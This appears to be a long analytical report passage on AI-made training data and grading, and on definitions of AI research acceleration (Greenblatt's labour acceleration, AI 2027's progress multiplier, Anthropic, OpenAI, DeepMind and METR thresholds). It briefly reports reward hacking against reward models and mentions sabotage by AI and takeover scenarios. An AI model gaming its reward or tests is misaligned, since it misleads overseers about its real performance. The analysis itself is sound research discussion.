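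The weakness of reward models is their accuracy. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers it had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other at a similar rate (72.6%), but the model's errors still leave room for reward hacking, as DeepSeek found. The remedy is to collect new labels as the model being trained changes, which brings back some of the cost and delay of human labelling. Lightman and colleagues did not use their reward model for RL, but they still collected most of PRM800K in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between them.

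It is debatable whether such a reward model counts as an earlier AI system. It fits the literal definition, because it is a finished model that helps to train another. But InstructGPT's reward model started as a small GPT-3 that OpenAI had pretrained itself, and contractors supplied its preference labels. A developer with no access to anyone's finished AI could build one as part of the same project, and should count the labels and computing as part of the project's cost, as with an earlier version of the model being trained. DeepSeek's reward model is different, because V3 supplied the judgments.

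Other cases are mixed. Lightman and colleagues built their main reward model from a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained, then trained it further on 1.5 billion tokens of maths text, of which about 130 million were synthetic. Because human labels were expensive, they also used this reward model in place of people to label data for smaller models, so for those models it was an earlier AI system. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses no human labellers. A model checks each step of a solution several times, and its combined verdicts become the labels. To find out what people could do with no AI judge of any kind, one would have to exclude all reward models and return to the costs in the table.

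### Needing fewer human judgments

Programmatic verifiers avoid the cost and the delay. Code scored all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's answers, and people only had to supply about 80,000 problems with answers or tests. Checking existing problems is quick. *MRMR* (2025), which built a test of expert-level search, reports that people took ten minutes to annotate a question and four to validate it. At that rate, 80,000 problems would take about nine person-years.

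Code can sometimes check the steps as well as the final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the model build solutions from predefined operations, and code checks that each operation receives and returns the right type of data. Unlike a reward model's judgment of a step, this check isn't affected by how persuasive the step is, but it misses errors that leave the types correct.

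Choosing which solutions people label also saves labour. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, since each was sure to expose a mistake by the model. In a smaller simulation, a similar method needed 2.6 times less data for the same result. If that saving carried over to RL, it would cut the $67 million for the 16-million-answer run to about $26 million. Small, carefully chosen sets of worked examples can work too, but Li and colleagues note that they do so only when the pretrained model already has the underlying skill.

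### What could change the estimate

The estimate depends most on how many answers people must grade directly. A reward model can cut that number by a factor of hundreds, and code can cut it to zero. The size of the run is also uncertain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's RL generated about two trillion tokens, which at 10,000 tokens an answer would be 200 million answers, nearly 40 times as many as DeepSeek's step count implies. The time per answer matters next, since going from five minutes to an hour multiplies the hours, cost and delay by twelve. Pay ranges from about $1 to $50 an hour, but it changes only the cost. The calculation already uses the top of that range, and work that takes an hour per answer usually needs well-paid people, so lower rates would mainly make the five-minute grading cheaper.

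The estimate assumes one grader per answer. If two people agree 72.6% of the time, each question has a right answer, and their errors are independent, then each person is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time but take three times the work. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of the HealthBench cases it studied had exactly two graders, so most disagreements couldn't be settled by majority vote. Detailed rubrics slow grading further. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, used GPT-4.1 to check each summary against a median of 12 criteria. A person with five minutes per summary would have 25 seconds for each criterion.

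Finding enough qualified people may be harder than paying them. For PRM800K, labellers had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. GDPval's experts needed at least four years in their occupation (they averaged 14) and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. MRMR's organizers advised annotators to do no more than ten questions a day, which is less than two hours of work. If graders of difficult answers can stay accurate for only that long each day, the developer needs almost five times as many people as the person-years suggest.

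People may also be unable to grade some answers well unaided. In its 2022 statement, OpenAI expected future models to do work that people would struggle to evaluate, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase. It planned to train models to help the evaluators. In one test, AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. A developer working without earlier AI systems would also lack that help.

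## Definitions of AI capability by research speed

Since 2024, several researchers and AI companies have proposed rating AI systems by how much they speed up AI research. Some proposals measure how fast a company's staff work, some how fast training methods improve, and some how fast the finished models get better. The proposals also use different baselines, such as a company limited to older AI or the pace of past years. These choices largely determine whether AI-made training data and AI grading add to an AI's rating.

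### Why speed instead of test scores

In the late-2024 post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt argues that research speed is close to what people worry about, because an AI that greatly speeds up AI research could soon lead to much stronger AI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic similarly argues that faster AI research alone could very quickly bring about every other danger on its list, including biological weapons and sabotage by AI.

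Greenblatt also considered rating an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, measured in human working time. He wasn't confident that task length would be the key variable, and he didn't see how to measure it even in principle, whereas he thought research speed could be measured. Another alternative was to describe how smart an AI seems, but he expected people to disagree radically about that.

Fixed tests also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because they could miss new risks or set off false alarms, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar problem when it and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely a dramatic speed-up in AI progress was, and how various test results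 would change their answer. Both groups of forecasters said it would make little difference if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks. Many expected AI to max out that test by 2027 anyway, and one participant thought developers would end up training for it, even unintentionally.

### Labour acceleration

Greenblatt defines an AI's labour acceleration as Y if having the AI helps a company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees work Y times faster would. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries. For example, a company with a $200 million payroll can spend another $200 million on AI help. It also gets a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to work the AI into its routines. Research on chips and other hardware doesn't count.

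In this thought experiment, the people run faster but the computers don't. A company whose staff thought and typed five times as fast would still have to wait for its experiments, so its research would speed up by less than five times. Greenblatt suggests another way to picture the measure, which is to estimate how much AI speeds people up on only the tasks that don't have to wait for computing or anything else outside the staff's control.

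The baseline is staff who have only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and GPT-4 had not come out. It is therefore fixed in time and includes some AI help. The post doesn't explain the date for labour acceleration, but it does for a higher level, at which AI beats top human experts at virtually all work they could do remotely, while being at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. The reason given there is that experts with the newest AI might hand it the whole task, so the AI would be compared with itself.

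Greenblatt uses the measure to name levels. He guesses that a "3x AI" would seem about as smart as a fairly weak junior engineer, though far more knowledgeable, faster and more persistent. A "10x AI" would seem like a median engineer at a top AI company. He finds the measure less useful once AI no longer needs human help, partly because it is hard to guess what such systems would be like.

The post didn't mention training data at first, but when a reader asked about it in the comments, Greenblatt replied that he meant AI speeding up work that employees do or would typically do. AI-written data and AI grading count if employees would otherwise have done that work. Not all AI-generated training data counts, because RL itself generates training data with AI. He admitted that this made the definition less precise, and offered a narrower version that covers only research engineering, in which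 the AI is as useful as making the company's research engineers X times more productive. An uplift trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, could in principle measure that.

Under the clarified wording, V3's 66,000 comparisons for R1's reward model would probably count, since people had done that kind of work for earlier chatbots. It is less clear whether grading millions of practice answers would count. Grading 16 million by hand would take about 670 person-years at five minutes each, and a company without AI graders would more likely have changed its training method than hired the people.

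### From labour to overall progress

Faster staff lead to faster AI progress, but by a smaller factor, for two reasons. Research needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff don't supply. And some AI progress comes from training models on more computing power, which better methods don't speed up. Greenblatt treats the first as a tax on the extra labour and assumes that software, meaning better methods as opposed to more computing, accounts for two fifths of progress:

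software speed = 1 + (labour acceleration − 1) × (1 − tax)

overall speed = 2/5 × software speed + 3/5.

With a labour acceleration of 3 and his guess of a 25% tax, the company gains two extra units of labour and keeps 1.5 of them, so software improves 2.5 times as fast. Overall progress is 2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 = 1.6 times as fast. The table gives his results for different taxes.

| Labour acceleration | No tax | Greenblatt's guess | 50% tax |
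|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 3.2x | 2.8x |

Greenblatt's guess for 10x implies a tax of about 39%, higher than for 3x. He compares this to tax brackets because computing power limits each further doubling of labour more than the one before.

The result depends heavily on how one models the bottleneck. Greenblatt also considers the square root of the labour acceleration a reasonable starting guess for the software speedup. On that rule, 3x labour gives about 1.7x software progress and only 1.3x overall progress, and 10x labour gives 1.9x overall progress instead of 3.2x.

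The two-fifths share also matters. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic estimated that the computing power used for frontier models had been growing 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold and improvements after pretraining another 3-fold. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated from their logarithms, which gives about 40% of the growth to computing and 60% to software. With a software share of three fifths, the same 3x AI would speed up overall progress 1.9 times.

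### AI 2027's progress multiplier

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In its supporting document *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define a "progress multiplier" as how much faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. They hold computing power almost fixed in both cases, so the multiplier leaves out progress from larger training runs, but it includes the effect of computing bottlenecks, which labour acceleration leaves out. They guess that a "superhuman coder" would make coding about 100 times as fast but give it a multiplier of only 5, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and discuss the results.

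Kokotajlo and Lifland use the multiplier to convert human research time into calendar dates. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher. If it isn't, their median guess is that people working without AI help would take four years to get from one to the other. With a multiplier of 5, that work would take about ten months, and with 25, their figure for the superhuman researcher, about two months. In their simulation, the multiplier rises along the way and the median time is 0.3 years. They also estimate multipliers of 250 and 2,000 for two later milestones. All these figures rest largely on their own judgment and on surveys of AI researchers.

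Their summary table describes the multiplier as a speed-up over "humans-only", but the fuller definition is the number of weeks that a company without any post-2024 AI would need to match one week of progress made with such AI. The comparison company therefore still has AI from 2024.

The cut-off also varied between the project's documents. In an online discussion, a member of the forecasting team realized that its survey of researchers had asked about speed compared with having no AI from after 2022, whereas he believed the figures beside the scenario assumed no AI from after 2023. The baseline in the forecasting models also included 2024 AI. When a reader asked why the team hadn't used "no AI help" as the baseline, he answered that comparing with something longer ago was harder and that a recent baseline was more convenient for modelling. The reader thought most people would assume the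 website's numbers were relative to no AI at all.

The size of the discrepancy depends on how useful the older AI was. Suppose 2024 AI already made software progress 1.2 times as fast as it would be with no AI. A multiplier of 5 relative to 2024 AI is then 6 relative to no AI, which changes little in a forecast this uncertain. But a multiplier of 1.3, the kind of number people were discussing for 2025, becomes 1.56, which nearly doubles the speedup from 30% to 56%.

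Kokotajlo and Lifland address AI-made data in an appendix. The company without AI may still use AI in a "static role" in training, such as generating synthetic data or distilling one model into another, and may run experiments on AI systems. It may not use AI to improve the training process, or to choose or carry out experiments. Both companies therefore have AI-made data, so it doesn't add to the multiplier. They don't mention grading in the appendix, though an AI grader that scores answers in a fixed way also seems to have a static role.

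RL environments are harder to classify. Elsewhere in the forecast, the authors treat designing, building and testing new training environments as engineering work, and estimate that people might need one to four years of it to train a superhuman researcher. An AI agent that builds those environments is doing that engineering, so its help should raise the multiplier. But the pipelines at Zhipu and Microsoft produce environments in much the same way as other companies produce worked solutions. The authors also expect synthetic data to relieve the bottleneck of collecting data from people, which sounds like a gain from AI rather than something both companies in the comparison already have.

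Both companies in the comparison also have the same workforce, the one the scenario's fictional leading company would have had if hiring had followed earlier trends. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by laying off researchers whom AI had replaced, since the remaining staff would get less done without AI.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its definition several times since it added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower one was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

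Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, the computing power that would have been needed to reach the same capability with older methods. The three growth rates it had estimated for 2018 to 2024 multiply to about 35-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3). The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). Anthropic would consider it met if it saw or projected that much growth in the world's most capable model, whichever company had trained it. The heading referred to an AI's ability to cause the acceleration, but the numerical test did not specify a cause.

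The lower threshold soon became hard to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but noted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. Later that month it replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0, which described the remaining speed threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

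Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it meant the first. On Greenblatt's figures, staff who work twice as fast would speed up overall progress only 1.3 times. To double overall progress, they would have to work about 4.3 times as fast, or faster if the computing tax rises.

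Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, changed the comparison again. Anthropic now considers the threshold met in either of two ways. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is that progress in aggregate capabilities is twice as fast, or Anthropic expects it to be, as both

- the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and
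- the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.

It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering caused much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.

To see why there are two rates, suppose effective compute grew 9-fold a year in the fastest period before AI help. Suppose growth would since have slowed to 4-fold a year without AI, but AI help raises it to 16-fold. Because growth compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly factor, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI. But doubling the earlier 9-fold rate would take 81-fold growth, so the threshold is not met. A measure such as the *AI 2027* multiplier, which only compares progress with and without AI, would still show a twofold speed-up.

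Anthropic made the July change with this kind of case in mind. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a feedback loop, in which better AI leads to still faster progress. If AI help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall trend may continue unchanged. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic itself gives the 9-fold and 81-fold figures. The 9-fold baseline combines a 3-fold increase in computing with a 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If computing still grew only 3-fold, reaching 81-fold would require algorithms to improve 27-fold in the year, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the baseline rate. Doubling overall progress would therefore mean tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

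Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports that contain the assessment. The company can act on the progress it expects, without waiting for a year of doubled progress. It announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold on that basis, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report it publishes with important parts removed. If it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to delay development as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained.

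### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other companies have put research speed into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two levels. AI reaches the lower level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the higher level when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it lets the company make a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

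The lower level is close to labour acceleration, while the higher one measures progress and sets a threshold well above Anthropic's doubling. Since OpenAI was already training reasoning models in 2024, any AI help with the data and grading for those models is part of the baseline. Only an improvement on that help would add to the measured speed.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework define one capability level as the point where using AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A separate level covers AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

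### METR's threefold acceleration

METR needed a definition specific enough to forecast for its survey. It asked for the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress would then be three times as fast as it was in those six years. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

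This bar is much higher than Anthropic's 2025 threshold because growth compounds. If growth is normally 35-fold a year, tripling the pace would mean growth of 35³, or about 43,000-fold, in a year, compared with about 1,000-fold for doubling the pace. If computing power still grew 4.2-fold a year, software would have to improve more than four times as fast as before.

METR defined effective compute more carefully than the companies did. Its definition compares an older, weaker model with a newer, stronger one. The increase in effective compute is how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model using the methods available when the older one was developed, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the newer model uses twice the computing power, and its methods halve the computing needed for a given performance, the increase is fourfold.

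The hard part of defining capability by research speed is deciding when two models perform equally well. Researchers have often used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but it misses improvements made after pretraining, including those that produce reasoning models. No single test works for models of very different strength. METR therefore imagined a panel of experts who would use tests and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. The panel is hypothetical, so no one has to make this judgment. METR saw signs that some participants still understood the concepts differently.

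### The definitions side by side

METR's definition counts acceleration from any cause. AI-made data and AI grading count if they help produce stronger models, just as a new chip or a larger budget does. The other definitions are meant to isolate AI's contribution, so they either specify whether it includes help with training data or leave that open.

| Definition | What speeds up | Compared with | Do AI-made data and AI grading count? |
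|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, labour acceleration | Work of a company's staff | Staff with AI public in January 2023 | Only where employees would otherwise do the work |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, progress multiplier | Software progress, with computing held fixed | The same company without post-2024 AI | Data and distillation don't, since both sides have them; grading not mentioned; building environments probably counts |
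| Anthropic, 2025 | Effective compute of the world's best model | Average for 2018 to 2024 | Yes, if they add to growth |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate AI capabilities | Expected rate and fastest past rate, both without significant AI contributions | Unclear; depends on whether they are "automation of research and/or engineering" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, higher level | Time to make a generational improvement | OpenAI's progress in 2024 | Only gains beyond the help already in use in 2024 |
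| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI progress | Historical rates | Probably, if they raise the rate |
| METR, threefold acceleration | Effective compute | 2018 to 2024 | Yes, whatever the cause |

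## What the dependence does to these definitions

Greenblatt's labour acceleration can't rate an AI if a company's staff couldn't make up for losing it however much they were sped up. A reader commenting under *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* suspected that reasoning models had already created this situation. Greenblatt replied with a narrower definition, the reader found a gap in it, and Greenblatt then suggested adding a separate test of overall progress.

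### The objection

The reader imagined a company with the budget of a leading developer and employees whose brains run at twice the normal speed, but with no earlier AI systems to write training data or judge answers. The reader was unsure whether that company could match the newest reasoning models, but thought it plausible that the current way of training them wouldn't work at all without AI help. The company would then need another method, which might be so much worse that faster staff couldn't make up the difference. If so, whatever AI helped to train the first reasoning models had already more than doubled its developer's research labour. The reader's example was GPT-4.1, which came out months after o1, but the argument works with any strong chat model of the time.

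This result doesn't fit Greenblatt's description of his levels. He guessed that a 3x AI could do tasks that take a person about four hours, sometimes working alone and asking for help when stuck. A chat model that picks the better of two answers is far less capable than that. If we accept the result, AI passed the 2x level in 2024. But Greenblatt wanted his levels to help people discuss when AI becomes dangerous, and a level that a chat model can pass by grading answers doesn't help much with that.

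The objection assumes that training would fail without AI help, but R1-Zero's results in maths and programming contests contradict this. The case is less clear for software engineering, which matters more for speeding up AI research and where R1-Zero did much worse than the conventionally trained V3. "Wouldn't work at all" is therefore too strong, but a company without AI help might still lose more than staff working at double speed could make up.

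### Replaceable and indispensable inputs

An invented formula shows how much depends on whether staff can make up for missing AI help. Suppose that

progress = (0.5 × Lʳ + 0.5 × Dʳ)^(1/r),

where L is the work of the company's staff and D is the data and grading work that AI does. Both start at 1, so progress is also 1. The number r, which can't be more than 1, sets how well one can stand in for the other. When r is close to 1, extra staff work makes up for missing AI work almost one for one. When r is below zero, the two are more like flour and eggs in a cake, and more of one does little good without the other.

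Without the AI, D = 0. If r is positive, the staff need 0.5 × Lʳ = 1 to bring progress back to 1, which gives L = 2^(1/r). They must work about 2.4 times as fast at r = 0.8 and 4 times as fast at r = 0.5. At r = 0 the formula becomes √(L × D), so progress is zero however fast the staff work, and the same is true for every negative r. The AI does the same work in all these cases, but it is rated 2.4x, 4x or not at all, depending on how the rest of the research works.

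Greenblatt's comparison company does have some AI, because his baseline allows anything public in January 2023. The reader's company had none, so the original objection applies to a human-only baseline, which Greenblatt doesn't use. If AI from January 2023 could do a tenth of the data and grading work, D would fall to 0.1, and the staff would have to run (2 − 0.1ʳ)^(1/r) times as fast.

| r | Speed needed with no AI (D = 0) | Speed needed with January 2023 AI (D = 0.1) |
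|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4x | 2.1x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 2.8x |
| 0 | No speed is enough | 10x |
| −0.1 | No speed is enough | 20x |
| −0.5 | No speed is enough | No speed is enough |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

The fixed date weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Some speed is now enough unless r is below about −0.3, but the ratings can still be absurdly high. At r = 0, a system that only writes data and grades answers counts as a 10x AI, even though Greenblatt expects a 10x AI to seem like a median engineer at a top AI company.

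The result also depends on how useful the old AI was. If it could do a hundredth of the work instead of a tenth, the rating at r = 0 would rise from 10x to 100x. Lambert's view that models became useful for this work only at about the level of GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, suggests that the share was small for hard reasoning tasks.

A fixed date also leaves open how to treat models that the comparison company trains along the way, and Greenblatt doesn't say. The company's fast-running staff would soon train something better than the AI of January 2023, and developers routinely use their own earlier models as graders, as DeepSeek did with V3. If the company may do the same, it regains most of D and the newer AI's rating drops. If it may not, it has to work without a tool it built itself.

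### When people can do the work

People can grade answers and write tasks, though the formula treats D as work that only AI can do. In the economist Jones's model of research (*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, 2025), people can do every task, and a research team gives a task to a machine only when the machine produces more per dollar. No machine in such a model is strictly indispensable, because doing without one only raises the cost of the research.

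That makes the rating finite, but it depends on how people would do the work. For example, a hypothetical company might have 1,000 research staff and a year to train a model whose RL produces 16 million answers. Grading them all by hand at five minutes each would take about 670 person-years, so the staff would have to work 1.67 times as fast to fit it in beside their usual work. At an hour per answer, grading would take 8,000 person-years, and they would have to work 9 times as fast.

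The company could instead train a reward model on human comparisons. DeepSeek used 66,000 comparisons for R1. At ten minutes each, that many would take people 5.5 person-years, so the staff would have to work only 1.006 times as fast.

The same AI grader speeds up the staff by 0.6% or by a factor of 9, depending on what one assumes the company would have done without it. The fairest comparison is with the cheapest method that produces an equally good model. For maths and code, that is often a programmatic verifier, so the rating stays close to 1. For open-ended work, a reward model trained on human labels may be good enough, but nobody has published a test of this on a recent frontier model.

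### Work that employees would typically do

Greenblatt answers the reader's case by counting only work that employees "might do or would typically do". No developer would have had its employees grade 16 million answers, so most of that grading drops out of the rating, and the chat model that did it is no longer a 2x AI. But what employees typically do changes as AI takes over their work. Suppose staff in 2022 spent a fifth of their time writing and checking training examples, and AI now does all of it. Measured by the habits of 2022, the AI frees a fifth of their time, so they get through their old workload 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. That speedup disappears if the rating uses the habits of 2026, because no employee has written training examples for years. An AI could therefore take over one job after another while its rating stayed near 1x.

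One remedy would be to base the list of typical work on January 2023, like the rest of the baseline. The list would include writing example answers and comparing chat responses, but very little about building environments for agents, which has since become a large part of what developers pay for. Greenblatt's other phrase, work that employees "would otherwise do", needs no date, but it brings back the question of what the company without AI would have done about grading.

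The word "employees" is also a problem, because outside contractors do much of this work, as they did for InstructGPT, and the business is much larger now. According to Epoch AI, the data company Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including RL environments. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.

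If contractors don't count, replacing a labelling firm adds nothing to an AI's rating, but replacing the same labellers would add something if the company employed them directly. A definition shouldn't depend on who employs the labellers. Counting by headcount would instead overrate the AI. If a company has 1,000 researchers and 5,000 part-time labellers, an AI that replaces the labellers would look like a 6x AI.

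Weighting people by pay gives more sensible results. If the kind of company Greenblatt describes has a payroll of $200 million and spends another $20 million on contractors, an AI that does all the contractors' work frees $20 million for other staff, which raises the labour available by 10%.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists generating training data, along with writing code and analysing papers, among the ways AI already assists AI research. It also includes better training data in its definition of software progress. On their account, an AI that suddenly became much better at producing data would speed up research, but it would not change Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier.

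### Compilers and chip-design software

AI developers depend completely on many tools that nobody calls researchers. Compilers, for example, translate code into instructions that a chip can execute, and chip-design software turns a circuit description into a layout of billions of transistors. No company could train a frontier model without these tools, however fast its staff worked, so a test that ranks tools by the effect of removing them would place both above any AI system. Jones's model also treats microscopes, telescopes and computers as research machines on the same terms as AI.

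How indispensable a tool is affects Greenblatt's rating only if the tool is newer than his baseline, January 2023. Compilers get no rating because they are older, so both companies in the comparison have them. AI graders of GPT-4's quality came two months after the baseline, so only one company has them. If he had chosen January 2024, both companies would have had GPT-4, and the reader's objection would have lost most of its force.

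Another way to value a tool is to measure how much a better version would add. In Jones's model, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending, at least in the short run. Compilers take up a tiny share of an AI company's budget, so a better compiler adds almost nothing, even though losing compilers would stop the company. In the invented formula above, raising D from 1 to 1.1 increases progress by about 5% for every r in the table. The speed-up needed to make up for removing the AI does depend on r, ranging from 2.4 times to cases where no finite speed-up is enough.

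Greenblatt's measure is meant to track the danger of a feedback loop, in which each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. For that danger, the value of a better AI system matters more than whether existing systems can be replaced. Compilers, for example, are impossible to replace, but that isn't enough to create such a loop.

AI graders resemble compilers in some tasks but not in others. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments on maths problems with formulas as answers, a good AI grader was far more useful than a weak one. But the good one already agreed with people almost every time, so a still better grader would add little there. Graders have much more room to improve on long pieces of writing and large software projects.

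The comparison with compilers is also limited because a better compiler still only compiles code, whereas a model that grades answers better than its predecessor is probably also better at writing code and designing experiments. Labour acceleration will usually reflect those improvements, because employees do that work.

### The reader's second case

The reader accepted the narrower definition as reasonable for now, but pointed out that it could fail in the opposite direction. An AI might be mediocre at the work people typically do, and so fall short of 2x, yet be so good at mass-producing RL environments that it sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The reader thought this unlikely in the short term.

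Greenblatt's wording can be read two ways, and only one of them underrates such an AI. If "typical work" means a kind of work, an AI that builds a million environments does the work of a very large number of engineers and gets a high rating, since engineers do build RL environments. If it means the amount employees would actually have built, only the time saved counts, so the AI rates about 1.05x for engineers who spend 5% of their time on environments. "Would otherwise do" fits the second reading better, and on that reading the reader has found a gap in the definition.

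In the invented formula, mass production means raising D while L stays at 1. Ten times as much AI work multiplies progress by 4.3 at r = 0.5, by 3.2 at r = 0, and by 2.3 at r = −0.5. At r = −0.5, no amount of AI work can multiply progress by more than 4, because staff work becomes the limit.

The reader's two worries are in tension because AI help is impossible to replace only when r is zero or below, while mass-producing that help can raise progress without limit only when r is zero or above. In real research, r needn't be constant. The first thousand environments might be indispensable for training an agent at all, and the next million might each add a little. Still, evidence that training depends on AI help isn't evidence that much more of it would cause an explosion.

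Jones also assumes that bottlenecks matter, and takes his equivalent of r to be below zero. If it is −1 and AI does a tenth of research tasks perfectly and for free, the same budget buys 1 ÷ 0.9² = 1.23 times as much progress, because people can move to the remaining tasks. If AI does half the tasks, the budget buys 4 times as much. An AI that only built environments would have to take over a large part of research before it could set off explosive progress.

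### Whether AI-built environments will speed up progress

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt (2025) responded in September 2025 to people who expected AI progress to jump once companies replaced crude environments with good ones. He argues that better environments had probably already driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, in which case further improvements would continue the trend without raising it. He thinks the long, steady trends in AI consist of many separate advances, each of which looks trend-breaking to people inside the companies.

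He applied the same reasoning to AI systems that build their own environments. Before an AI can build good ones almost alone, it will be able to help people build mediocre ones, so the gains should arrive gradually. He conceded that this could in principle accelerate progress in the same way as automated AI research, but he didn't expect much acceleration in the overall rate. He roughly guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments. To do the same, an AI would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in about three years.

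On the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works, a reader wondered why this didn't play a larger part in his forecast. Greenblatt expected "substantial gains" from automating the work well before AI could do it alone, and the reader saw this as a plausible way for AI to start improving itself. On the AI Alignment Forum, Vladimir_Nesov instead questioned the timing. Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chat models, and Google took more than two years. At that pace, companies would start to do RL well only in 2026 or 2027, so the trend up to 2025 could not have included the full effect of good environments.

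Another reason to doubt that AI-built environments are indispensable is that a large developer could afford to pay people to build them instead. Greenblatt estimates that such a developer could spend about a billion dollars, or 5% of its budget, on environments. That would buy a million of them at $1,000 each, enough at his rates to pay a decent software engineer for ten hours of work on each one.

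The harder problem is growing that fast. Greenblatt thinks a company could reasonably spend about as much on making an environment as on the computing used to train with it, which he puts at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. A commenter called jsd thought this too low. At $15 per million tokens, one attempt using 500,000 tokens would cost $7.50, so 64 attempts in each of five training runs would cost $2,400 per task. Greenblatt answered that companies pay perhaps a third of the price they charge customers, and that most tasks need fewer tokens. But he expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL computing, because they have an industrial process for buying more chips but not for buying good environments. AI that builds environments would relieve this shortage, which is the strongest reason to expect it to speed up progress.

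By the spring of 2026 Greenblatt had become less sceptical about fast progress in general. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, and he now expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. He thought AI could succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided that checking the result was easy and took few resources, and that the task needed few new ideas. AI does well on such tasks because it can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until they pass.

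The future of AI-built environments depends on whether AI can check them. Greenblatt lists building RL environments among the tasks that "might or might not" belong to the easy group. It isn't simple to tell whether an environment is reasonable, and nobody knows how much harm it does if a fairly large share are flawed. Zhipu and Microsoft could check environments that AI built from old software projects against fixes people wrote. An AI that writes everything itself, as in *Envs-FORGE*, has no such outside check.

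Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress argues that much of the efficiency gain researchers credit to better algorithms probably comes from better data, including synthetic data and distillation. It cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took only 3% as much computing to train. If most progress works this way, a definition that excludes AI-made data misses a large part of what AI contributes.

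Two things weaken the argument. DistilBERT needed a stronger teacher, so it shows that distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, not that distillation can advance the frontier. The newsletter notes that some studies found very fast software progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes experiments to isolate how much of the gain comes from data. These would come closer than anything now available to measuring the r in the invented formula.

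### Adding a test of overall progress

Greenblatt suggested a definition to close the gap the reader had found. An AI would reach the level if it accelerated the labour that people would otherwise or typically do by 2x, or if overall AI progress was more than 1.5 times as fast, "due to AI usage, or maybe just for whatever reason".

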